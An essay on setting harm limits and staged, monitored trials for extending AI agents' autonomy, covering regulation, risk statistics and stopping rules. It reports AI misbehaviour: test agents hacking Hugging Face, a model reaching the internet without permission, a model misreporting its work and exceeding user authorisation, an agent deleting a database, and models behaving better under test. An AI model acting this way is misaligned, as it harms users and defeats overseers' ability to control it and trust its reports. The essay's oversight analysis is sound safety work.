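A *harm limit* is a maximum probability or size of harm that applies however large the expected benefit is. Suppose a regulator sets a limit of 1 in a million a year for trillion-dollar disasters, and experts disagree about whether a company's plan would exceed it. The probability still has to be estimated, but the limit can change who has to prove what. Without the limit, the company could adopt the most optimistic expert's estimate and go ahead. If the regulator sets the limit and also puts the burden of proof on the company, the company has to show that the risk is below 1 in a million a year, which it currently can't do.

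A limit on the size of the harm is often more useful, because it depends much less on the probability. Suppose the company splits the payment system into separate parts, so that no single fault can cost more than $100 million. Even with the pessimist's probability, the expected loss is $10,000 a year. If splitting the system reduces the benefit from $50 million to $40 million, the extension is still clearly worthwhile. The separation might fail in a real disaster, but even if it failed one time in a hundred, the expected loss would be about $1 million a year.

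A limit that is too low can forfeit large benefits. If the optimist is right, refusing the extension loses $49.9 million a year, and in a hospital the equivalent loss could include lives. A fixed limit also implies different values for the same harm, depending on the benefit refused. Refusing a $50 million benefit because the risk is just over 1 in a million means treating the trillion-dollar disaster as a $50 trillion one. Refusing a $5 billion benefit for the same reason means treating it as a $5,000 trillion one.

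This is a strong objection to applying one limit to everything. It is weaker when the limit covers a class of similar activities and whoever sets it considers what those activities are worth. It also makes sense to set the limit in advance, because a company that has already built a product will be tempted to decide that whatever risk it poses is acceptable.

### How do other industries choose a number?

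*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) made an early case for applying such limits to the most capable general-purpose AI systems. It draws on industries that have used risk limits for decades. In US aviation, the chance of a failure that prevents a plane from flying on and landing safely should be no more than 1 in a billion per flight-hour. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

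When a risk falls between two such limits, many regulators require operators to make it "as low as reasonably practicable". An operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of further measures would be grossly disproportionate to their benefit. Suppose the payment company's risk is 1 in 100,000, and a new check would halve it, preventing $5 million of expected loss a year. An ordinary cost-benefit test would justify spending up to that much on the check each year, but this rule can require the company to spend more.

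Some regulators are especially strict about large accidents. The Dutch nuclear industry's limit for an accident that kills 10 people is a yearly probability of 1 in 100,000, and an accident that kills N times as many people must be N² times less likely. The limit for an accident that kills 1,000 people is therefore 1 in a billion. This reduces the expected number of deaths allowed from 1 in 10,000 a year for the smaller accident to 1 in a million for the larger one. Someone who cared only about expected deaths would have no reason for this difference.

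Koessler and colleagues found that most regulators seem to copy their numerical limits on harm from other industries or countries, and few do a systematic cost-benefit analysis. The acceptable yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion. Shipping regulators did try to account for benefits. They used airlines' revenue to estimate how much benefit aviation produces for each death, then applied that ratio to ships. This method would work badly for AI if much of AI's value, such as scientific discoveries, never appears in a company's revenue.

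Official guidance often tells operators to ignore benefits when a risk is above the unacceptable level. Koessler and colleagues think this rule is for applying a limit, and that whoever sets the limit should always consider benefits. This distinction resolves much of the conflict between harm limits and expected value. A regulator can weigh benefits once for a whole class of activities, then stop each company from reopening the question whenever it has a valuable product.

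A limit also needs a clear scope. US aerospace regulators once allowed a risk of 30 in a million for each of three dangers during a rocket launch. They later replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together, which is about the same total. Allowing 100 in a million for each danger would have roughly tripled the permitted risk. An AI company could accidentally multiply its permitted risk in the same way if it split one extension of autonomy into ten and tested each against the full limit.

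### Where do the limits for AI stand?

AI companies mostly use *capability thresholds*, which trigger safety measures when a model can do something dangerous, such as finding and exploiting unknown software flaws. A model's abilities are easier to test than the chance that someone will use them to cause a disaster. Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk limits to help set the capability thresholds, and then relying mainly on the thresholds. They think risk estimates are too unreliable to determine decisions on their own, and that strict limits would give companies a reason to produce low estimates.

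By early 2026, AI companies' thresholds were still far less quantitative than aviation's. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) found in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* that companies generally gave no probabilities and used vague terms such as "meaningful" or "significant" help to attackers. Among those that did give numbers, Magic used a tenfold fall in the cost of certain attacks, and xAI defined a catastrophe as more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. But neither figure is a complete harm limit, because neither includes the probability of the harm. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes threshold definitions as largely qualitative or based on capabilities.

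Jackson and colleagues propose using *Bayesian networks*, which break a risk into linked events and assign each event a probability that depends on the events before it. For example, suppose there is a 10% chance each year that criminals attack a certain hospital's computers. Without AI, there is a 5% chance that their software is expert-level. Expert-level software succeeds 30% of the time, and other software succeeds 2% of the time. The yearly chance of a successful attack is then

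0.10 × (0.05 × 0.30 + 0.95 × 0.02) = 0.34%

If an AI model raises the chance of expert-level software from 5% to 20%, the yearly chance of a successful attack rises to 0.76%, so the model adds 0.42 percentage points. If new tests then raise the 20% estimate to 40%, the yearly chance of a successful attack becomes 1.32%, and the model adds 0.98 points. If the limit on added risk were 0.5 points, the new estimate would move the model from below the limit to above it.

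This is much better than arguing about what "meaningful" means, because people can see which number they disagree about. But a network can't make up for missing knowledge. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that data on AI-enabled attacks are scarce, experts disagree, and networks need regular maintenance. If the experts on the payment system built a network, they could still disagree by a factor of 1,000. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) also bases its limits on expected harm, but finds the evidence on biological risks too limited to support a number.

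Uncertainty is a reason to leave a safety margin. If an estimate could be ten times too low, a company with a risk limit of 1 in a million should proceed only if its estimate is below 1 in 10 million. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reports that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires a safety margin but that companies often leave it out. It also finds no settled method for combining a model's different risks. A model could meet separate limits for cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control and still have an unacceptable total risk.

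### Do companies count the benefits?

In its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, Meta writes that it considers both benefits and risks when deciding how to develop and release models, and that benefits are hard to quantify. But if a model could substantially contribute to a catastrophe, Meta commits to releasing it only after safeguards have reduced the risk to "moderate or lower". Benefits can influence which safeguards Meta chooses, but the framework's table of risk thresholds makes no exception to this requirement for very useful models.

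Google DeepMind gave benefits a larger role in its September 2025 framework. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) quotes the company as saying it may adjust its recommended security levels if the benefits of openly releasing a model outweigh the risks.

*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) reports on a meeting in Oxford where experts from government, industry, universities and civil society discussed the same problem. They concluded that benefits should count but that nobody can yet measure them well enough to compare them with risks. For example, it's hard to predict how much a particular model will help to cure cancer. The paper recommends focusing on harm until measurement improves.

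Setting a limit on harm without looking at benefits is reasonable for the release of a general-purpose model, which people will use in millions of ways. But such a limit still implies a judgment about how much benefit would justify the harm. The approach also fits narrow extensions of autonomy less well. A team that wants its coding agent to run without prompts can count finished tasks and hours saved, and should do so.

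### Marginal risk

Companies often judge a model by its *marginal risk*, which is the risk a decision adds to what would exist without it. This is the right measure for a single decision, because both harms and benefits should be compared with what would happen otherwise. If criminals can already get the same help elsewhere, withholding a model loses its benefits and prevents little crime.

The company should measure the increase in absolute terms. As Koessler and colleagues point out, a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. The company also has to choose a baseline, which could be a world without AI, last year's models, or what competitors offer today. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* finds that developers use inconsistent baselines. A company that always compares its new model with the latest existing one can add a lot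 of risk over successive models without ever reporting a large increase.

Many developers can also each add a little. If ten developers each create an independent 1% chance of catastrophe, the total is

1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 9.6%

Each of them can truthfully say that it adds no more than one percentage point. To keep the total at 1%, a regulator would have to hold each developer to about 0.1%. (If all ten would fail from exactly the same cause, the total would be only 1%, but then one developer's fault would be everyone's.)

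Marginal risk becomes even more misleading as the danger grows. Suppose each developer has an independent 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. With nine developers, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 86.6%. A tenth raises it by only 2.7 points, to 89.3%. The tenth developer's product is as dangerous as everyone else's, but its marginal risk looks small because the others have already made catastrophe likely.

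Williams and colleagues found that, as of October 2025, at least six companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred to their competitors' models when judging risk. Anthropic and OpenAI explicitly allowed themselves to weaken their safeguards if a competitor released a similarly dangerous model without equivalent ones. To do so, OpenAI would have to confirm the facts, admit the change publicly, avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk, and stay more protective than the competitor.

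The argument for these policies is that holding back alone may reduce the total risk very little. How little depends on what attackers do. Suppose they have a 2% chance of causing a disaster with a weakly protected model and a 0.5% chance with a strongly protected one, and a competitor has already released a weakly protected one. If all attackers know about it and can easily switch, the risk is 2% whatever the company does. But if 30% of attackers would stay with the company's better-known model, strong safeguards keep the risk at

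0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 0.5% = 1.55%

Weakening them would add 0.45 points. Williams and colleagues doubt that attackers always know which model is most dangerous, and add that attackers may combine two models with different strengths. The argument is even weaker for accidents. If a chatbot gives dangerous health advice, the harm grows with the number of people who use it, and a competitor's bad chatbot doesn't protect anyone from this one.

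Companies may also misjudge a competitor's safeguards, many of which are secret. And if everyone follows the same policy, the least careful developer sets the standard for the whole industry. A regulator would be unlikely to let an airline cut back on maintenance because another airline has had more crashes.

Still, the companies are right that one developer's restraint has a limited effect. In the example, it lowers the risk from 2% to 1.55%, while strong safeguards at both companies would lower it to 0.5%. This supports a common rule more than it supports weaker safeguards. Until such a rule exists, a company should consider both the risk it adds and the total risk, and should be very reluctant to accept a small addition to an unacceptable total.

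### When someone else bears the loss

In the earlier example of a coding agent, a harmless command was worth $20 and a harmful one cost $5,000. Without a check, running a command was worthwhile if its chance of harm was below 0.40%. But suppose the company that runs the agent bears only a tenth of the loss and its customers bear the rest. A harmful command then costs the company $500, so the company gains on average from running any command whose chance of harm is below 3.8%.

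At a risk of 2%, the company expects to gain $9.60 from each command, while everyone together loses $80.40. This can happen even if the company is careful and calculates its own gain correctly, because its calculation omits most of the harm.

The gap can be much larger for a catastrophe. If the payment company is worth $10 billion, it can't lose more than that, even if it causes $1 trillion of damage. The company would then break even at a risk of 1 in 200, while society would break even at 1 in 20,000. Jackson and colleagues add that people exposed to a risk they didn't choose are often poorly placed to make their objections heard, and that safety standards can be slow to reflect public opinion.

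Liability, insurance and rules can each reduce this gap.

| Remedy | How it helps | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Liability | The company pays for harm it causes, so it has a reason to prevent it | Victims must usually prove the cause, and the company can't pay more than it has |
| Insurance | Premiums make the company pay for risk before anything goes wrong | Insurers exclude or cap the largest losses, and a flat premium doesn't reward care |
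| Rules | They apply before any harm and don't depend on the company's wealth | Regulators may know less than the company, and a bad rule can block useful work |

Liability is a good remedy for moderate harms with a clear cause. If customers could recover the full $5,000, the company would go back to the 0.40% threshold. Liability works less well when several companies contribute to the same harm. Williams and colleagues give the example of a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where any two exposures would have caused the disease. Each mine could argue that its own precautions would have made no difference. Courts in some places would hold each mine liable anyway, so a mine would gain much less by blaming the others' carelessness.

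Insurance helps most when the premium depends on how the company uses its agents, because the company then saves money by taking precautions such as separating permissions and testing backups. But the $50 million of cover that Munich Re offers for model errors is only 0.005% of a trillion-dollar loss. Liability and insurance leave the public with most of the loss from a catastrophe, so the case for rules that apply in advance is much stronger for catastrophes. Koessler and colleagues also think that regulators should ideally set the limits, because they have more legitimacy and better incentives than the companies.

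### A duty that doesn't wait for a calculation

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is a rule of this kind. It requires human oversight of systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, credit scoring and critical infrastructure, but not most coding agents. Developers must design each system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, watch for their own tendency to trust it too much, override its output and stop it. For some uses of remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, two people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

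A company can't escape the Act's oversight duty by showing that its system has a higher expected value without oversight. Companies must still use judgement, because oversight must be proportionate to the system's risks, its autonomy and the context. The Act also can't ensure that tired reviewers stay attentive. Anthropic's testers could reject any command they saw, but they let 86% of the dangerous ones through. A company that takes the word "effectively" seriously would have to measure what share of dangerous commands its reviewers catch.

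The Act, adopted in 2024, originally applied this duty to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it to no later than December 2027 for uses such as hiring and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Companies should check which date currently applies to their systems.

### Should full autonomy be off limits?

Mitchell and colleagues want a stricter limit that no calculation can override. They argue that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents, which can write and run code beyond preset constraints and form the top level of their scale. They see no clear benefit in full autonomy and many foreseeable harms.

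Mitchell and colleagues' best argument is that people could lose the ability to correct mistakes. A system that can write code without restriction might get around the controls people rely on to stop it. Actions that seem safe one at a time can also combine in harmful ways that nobody foresaw. They point to a false alarm in 1980, when US computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. Crews began preparing for war, and people discovered the error only by checking other warning systems.

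This argument holds without a precise probability. If less autonomous systems provide nearly all of the benefit, giving up the rest is a small loss compared with keeping the power to stop a disaster. In the payment example, a reliable off-switch that costs $1 million a year and prevents half of the disasters is worthwhile if the chance of disaster is above 1 in 500,000. The company could sensibly buy it without knowing which expert is right.

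But the argument assumes that human control works, that it has only small downsides, and that other developers won't build the fully autonomous systems instead. The 1980 example supports the value of human checks when people have time and independent information. It is weaker evidence for their value when one person approves hundreds of commands a day, or when an emergency is over before anyone can respond.

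The strongest argument against such a limit is that refusing a system can also lead to deaths. Mitchell and colleagues themselves mention robots that could defuse bombs or work in places too dangerous for people, and they acknowledge that supporters of more general AI hope it will help with hunger and climate change. Deaths that a refused system would have prevented are easy to overlook because nobody can identify the people it would have saved.

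Suppose a fully autonomous system for emergency care would save 200 more lives a year than one that waits for human approval, but might cause a disaster that kills a million people. Counting only expected deaths, full autonomy is better if the yearly chance of disaster is below 1 in 5,000. If the chance is 1 in 100,000, full autonomy would save 200 lives a year and cause 10 expected deaths from disaster.

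This case depends on two assumptions: that the estimate of 1 in 100,000 is trustworthy, or at least that the true figure is very unlikely to be above 1 in 5,000, and that saving the 200 lives requires full autonomy. Perhaps the system could act immediately within fixed limits on drugs and doses, while doctors kept the power to stop it. If this saved 190 of the 200, refusing full autonomy would lead to 10 more deaths a year, and the break-even chance would fall to 1 in 100,000.

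In the original example, a two-year delay would lead to 400 deaths, which is terrible but limited. A disaster that also destroyed people's ability to regain control could go on causing harm indefinitely. Delay is therefore easier to justify if the company uses the time to learn something, for example through a staged trial, than if it just waits.

In practice, the two sides conflict less often than the phrase "full autonomy" suggests. A coding agent can run for hours without asking permission and still be unable to leave its sandbox, access the backups or disable its off-switch. Mitchell and colleagues' argument is a good reason to enforce those constraints, but not to bring back a prompt before every command. The hard cases are those in which the benefit depends on removing the constraints. In those cases, the people proposing more autonomy should have to show that the risk is below a limit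 they didn't choose, and the people refusing it should have to estimate how many lives or how much welfare would be lost as a result.

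## How should an extension be tried, watched and withdrawn?

A team often can't tell whether an extension is safe until it tries it. Suppose there is a 70% chance that a year without prompts would go well and be worth 10, and a 30% chance that it would go badly and cost 30. (These numbers are invented.) Adopting the extension outright is worth

0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 30 = −2

If the team has to take it or leave it, it should leave it. But the team could first run without prompts on a tenth as many tasks as it handles in a year. The trial costs 0.2 on average, a tenth of the expected loss from full adoption. If the trial reveals whether the extension is good, the team then adopts it for a year only if it is, which adds 0.7 × 10 = 7. The whole plan is worth 6.8. (If the trial takes up a tenth of the year's tasks instead of coming before the year, the plan is worth 6.1.)

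Economists call the value of being able to decide later, with more information, *option value*. In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher argued that because building on wild land can't be undone, while land left alone can still be built on later, a project should go ahead only if it is expected to do better than break even. A landowner can learn by waiting, but a team learns about an AI agent mostly by using it, so option value can be a reason to make a small extension now.

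The plan is worth 6.8 only if the trial always exposes a bad extension. If the trial does so half the time, the plan is worth 2.3, and if it does so less than about 24% of the time, the team should refuse the extension. Some problems don't appear in a small trial. A tenth of the usual tasks may not create a backlog at code review, and attackers have little reason to target an agent that few people use.

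The team must also be able to undo the damage. If a bad extension does the full harm of 30 even during the trial, because the agent wipes the only copy of the database, the plan is worth −1.3. Running the trial on a copy, or keeping backups that the agent can't reach, avoids this. Changes in how people work can also make an extension hard to withdraw. If managers have doubled everyone's workload on the assumption that the prompts are gone, the team will find it difficult to bring them back.

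### What can a team conclude from a clean record?

Suppose the agent has run n commands without causing harm. If each command independently has a chance p of causing harm, the chance of no harm in n commands is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So the team can say with 95% confidence that the harm rate is below 3/n, since a higher rate would have produced at least one harm more than 95% of the time. After 3,000 commands without harm, that upper limit is 0.1%.

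The team needs a longer record to rule out a lower rate of harm. For the break-even rate of 0.40% in the earlier example, 750 clean commands are enough. For a harm limit of 1 in a million, the team would need three million.

If the true rate of harm equals the rate the team is trying to rule out, a trial of this size will cause three harms on average. A company might accept three $5,000 mistakes, but not the collapse of a payment system. Clean records therefore can't be the main evidence that a system won't cause a catastrophe.

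The 3/n rule also assumes that every command is a separate piece of evidence. Suppose the 3,000 commands came from 100 sessions of 30. Commands in the same session share a task, a user and any misunderstanding between them, so harms tend to come in clusters. With m commands per session and a correlation of ρ between them, the *effective sample size* is

n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

A correlation of 0.3 means roughly that if one command in a session is harmful, each of the others has a 30% chance of being harmful too. The effective sample is then 3,000 ÷ 9.7, or about 309, and the limit on the harm rate rises from 0.1% to about 1%.

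| Correlation within a session | Effective sample | Harm rate is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 769 | 0.4% |
| 0.3 | 309 | 1% |
| 1 | 100 | 3% |

A team that doesn't know the correlation should use the bottom row, which is equivalent to counting sessions instead of commands. Many short sessions are better evidence than a few long ones. At a correlation of 0.3, 1,000 sessions of three commands provide as much evidence as 1,875 independent commands, about six times as much as 100 sessions of 30 commands.

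A clean record is informative only if someone would have noticed any harm. If the team notices half of all harms, every limit in the table doubles. A record with an incident is still useful. With one harm in n independent commands, the 95% limit is about 4.7/n, and with two it is about 6.3/n.

### When the record stops applying

A clean record is evidence about the model and the tasks that produced it. A team might have 750 clean sessions, of which only the last 50 used the current model. Those 50 alone put the share of harmful sessions below 6%, whereas all 750 would put it below 0.4%. The older sessions still provide some evidence about the current model, but nobody knows how much.

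An agent's tasks also change, partly because people who trust its good record give it harder work. The same permission can therefore become more dangerous over time. A hundred sessions of writing documentation without incident are weak evidence that the agent can safely change a database.

A model may also behave better when it can tell that someone is testing it. Even if it doesn't, tests can miss problems because they don't resemble real use. The best remedy is to measure harm in ordinary work and to keep measuring after the trial ends.

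According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company gave some employees monitored access that year to a model built to work alone for long periods, and saw unwanted behaviour that its tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions for longer, and added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging one action at a time. It then restored limited access.

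OpenAI also replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be low-severity. This is encouraging, but the test was easy because OpenAI had designed the safeguards with those failures in mind. The company also reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards in several weeks after access resumed, but nobody can calculate an upper limit on the harm rate from that without knowing the number of sessions.

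The sequence is still a good example of a trial that worked, because the problem showed up while the deployment was small enough for OpenAI to stop.

### Checking the results every day

A team will probably check its incident log every day and stop the trial when it thinks it has enough evidence, which can make a dangerous agent look safe. Suppose the true harm rate is 1%, and the team wants a run of 299 clean commands, which would normally show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. After every incident, someone adjusts the agent's instructions and restarts the count. Even if the adjustments leave the rate at 1%, the agent will eventually complete a clean run by chance if the team keeps restarting.

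If the adjustments do nothing, each new count still has a 5% chance of reaching 299. The team will eventually get its clean run, after about 1,900 commands and 19 incidents on average. That run will appear to show that the rate is below 1% when it isn't.

The team can avoid this with a test that stays valid whenever it stops. One such test is a betting game. The team starts with $1 of play money and bets against the claim that the harm rate is 1% or more. Each clean command multiplies the money by about 1.00505, and each harm halves it. If the harm rate is exactly 1%, the average multiplier is

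0.99 × 1.00505 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 1

so the game is fair, and at any higher rate the team loses on average. In a game like this, the chance of ever turning $1 into $20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the team plays and however often it checks. If the team reaches $20, it can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that the harm rate is below 1%.

This takes 595 commands if there are no incidents. One incident raises the number of clean commands needed to 733, and the team may not restart the test to erase it. The test needs this many commands so that it can survive an incident. A bolder bet would need only 299 clean commands, but would lose all its accumulated evidence at the first incident.

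Bhardwaj and colleagues built a test of this kind for groups of agents, using work by the mathematicians Abraham Wald, Jean Ville and Herbert Robbins. The test certified at most 4.71% of systems that didn't meet the standard, whatever share of the money was bet.

The test requires that, if the claim being tested is true, the chance of harm never drops below the limit, given what has happened so far. The results don't have to be independent. Commands within a session can break this requirement, because a clean start may mean that the session is easy and later commands are less likely to cause harm. The coding team should therefore place one bet per session.

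### How people widen permissions in practice

Few people do anything like this before giving an agent more freedom. According to The Decoder, a February 2026 Anthropic study of millions of interactions found that new users of Claude Code let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. Among people who had used it for roughly 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. These experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with about 5% for new users.

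Anthropic thinks experienced users are replacing approvals with interruptions. That is plausible, but the rise in automatic approval could also have other causes. Anthropic notes that manual approval was the default at the time, so part of the rise may come from people taking a while to change the setting. Cautious users may also be more likely to quit before their 750th session.

The rise in interruptions is weak evidence that experienced users catch more harm, because people gave various reasons for interrupting. In 32% of cases they supplied missing technical context or a correction, but in 17% the agent was slow or stuck, and in 7% they already had enough help.

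People also checked a smaller share of actions on harder tasks. Among customers who use Anthropic's models through its programming interface, some form of human oversight covered 87% of actions on simple tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. If complex tasks are riskier, a larger share of their actions should be checked. The difference may arise only because complex tasks involve many more actions, so the same amount of attention covers a smaller share of them.

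Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest 0.1% of Claude Code's work steps also grew, from under 25 minutes to over 45, while the median stayed around 45 seconds. The increase was steady and didn't jump when new models came out, so Anthropic suspects that growing trust and more ambitious tasks contributed, along with improvements to the product. An agent's autonomy can therefore grow a lot without anyone deciding to extend it.

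Of the people who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permissions and oversight, 31.8% said they watch an agent less after it has been reliable several times, and 40.2% said they sometimes let it run with little active monitoring. One interviewee worried about permissions at first, but stopped caring after seeing many similar requests. Another said they had three hours to deliver something and didn't read any of it.

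About 70% of these people did say they supervise more closely when the work is important or risky, and 77% said they take more care over requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. They were volunteers describing their own behaviour, so the true figures may be lower.

Being "reliable several times" is weak evidence, because even ten clean sessions are compatible with harm in a quarter of all sessions. Someone with 750 clean sessions has much better evidence, but probably gathered it across several models.

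Salerno and colleagues also warn against software that learns a user's preferences from past approvals, since tired or hurried people may have given many of them. A team can reasonably give an agent wider permissions for good work, but it has to check the work rather than rely on past approvals.

### What OpenAI stopped, and what it required before restarting

AI companies have more formal procedures for their own models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages: research in isolated environments, use by employees, and public release. A model needs a safety review to move to the next stage. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It acknowledges that these requirements slow its releases.

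OpenAI adopted much of this after July 2026, when it disclosed that agents it was testing had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced that the company had stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold while it used smaller runs to gather evidence about the models' behaviour. This is a staged trial like the one in the opening example, and it has the same limitation. If the largest model can do things that the smaller ones can't, some of its problems won't show up in the smaller runs.

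OpenAI also set a rule for pausing runs. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), new monitoring tools should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, they must pause the run. This is a sensible default because nobody has to prove that something is wrong before the run is paused.

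On 20 September, a model in training reached the internet when it wasn't supposed to. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that the monitoring system detected this and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert. But the run didn't stop automatically as expected, and staff were confused about whether it should have. Someone shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later.

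OpenAI then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, the company decided that before restarting it had to confirm that it had closed the gap and attack the system in further tests. It also decided not to resume training the model involved. Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) adds that OpenAI promised to resume only when confident that it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again in future.

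Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that training restarted on 1 October without access to the live internet. The models use a stored copy of the web instead. Such a partial withdrawal is often better than granting full permission or none, because it removes the permission that caused the trouble and keeps most of the benefit.

OpenAI's conditions were good but incomplete. Engineers can check whether they have closed a particular gap, but it is much harder to check whether the company is "confident" unless it decides beforehand what evidence would make it so. OpenAI intends to keep the internet restriction until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but Engadget notes that the company didn't describe those safeguards. OpenAI also judged whether its own conditions were met, even though it lost out with every day of delay.

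OpenAI accepted that loss in September, when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model due for release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in some tests the model didn't accurately disclose what it had done, and that it tended to go beyond what users had authorised without checking with them. These faults would have caused harm directly and made supervision harder, since people often rely on an agent's own account of its work.

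OpenAI has since built a system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. In September, this would have helped only after someone gave the order. The August rule allows up to an hour between detecting a problem and deciding to pause, which is far longer than the halt itself takes. Even 35 seconds is too slow to prevent some harms, as when PocketOS's agent deleted the company's database in nine seconds. Stopping an agent limits damage that builds up over time, but preventing sudden, irreversible damage requires a check before the agent acts.

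### A stopping rule fixed in advance

The time to decide when to withdraw an extension is before it starts, while nobody has a deadline that depends on it. The coding team's rule might look like this, assuming that it runs about 100 sessions and 3,000 commands a month:

| Element | The team's rule |
|---|---|
| Scope | Bug fixes only, with the current model |
| Expiry | The prompts return after three months unless the team renews the extension |
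| Serious harm | Lost customer data or a leaked credential |
| Minor harm | Anything else that takes over an hour to repair |
| Immediate pause | One serious harm, or the failure of an assumption the extension relies on |
| Pause on a count | The eighth minor harm in a calendar month |
| Who stops the agent | The developer on duty, within 30 minutes of an alert unless it is clearly false |
| What happens next | The prompts return, and someone checks any half-finished work |
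| Restart | The team finds the cause, tests the fix on new cases, and begins with a smaller trial |

The expiry date makes withdrawal the default, so a trial can't become permanent just because nobody reviews it. Three months without serious harm would give the team 300 sessions, enough to estimate that serious harm occurs in less than about 1% of sessions. If the team considers that limit too high, it should plan a longer trial now instead of discovering the problem at the renewal meeting. The extension ends early if the model is replaced, because the trial record covers only the old model.

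The team should write down its assumptions because they can fail before any harm occurs. OpenAI's safety case assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any successful attempt. Once the model reached the internet, the argument for letting it run no longer held, whether or not it had damaged anything. If the coding team finds that its agent can reach the backups, it should likewise treat its argument for letting the agent run as no longer valid.

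The limit of eight is based on an accepted rate of one minor harm per 1,000 commands, or three a month. If harms are independent, that rate will produce eight or more in only about 1.2% of months. If the rate triples, the count will reach eight in about 68% of months. The team can check the count every day without making false alarms more likely, because the count only goes up during the month and the 1.2% covers the whole month.

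A pause after one serious harm is much more sensitive. If the team accepts a rate of one serious harm per 1,000 sessions, an extension at that rate has a 26% chance of causing at least one in 300 sessions. The team should therefore expect some pauses to prove unnecessary and shouldn't treat a pause as proof that the extension has failed. If every pause becomes a permanent ban, developers will have a strong reason not to report the next incident.

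Under the restart rule, the team can begin a new count only if it has changed something that plausibly caused the harm, and it should keep the old incidents on the record. Someone who doesn't benefit from the restart should approve it. The team should change the rule only between trials, and with the same person's approval.

Finally, the team should practise stopping the agent before an emergency. OpenAI expected its run to stop automatically, and learned during a real incident that it wouldn't. A developer can check this in advance by raising a false alert and timing how long the agent keeps working.
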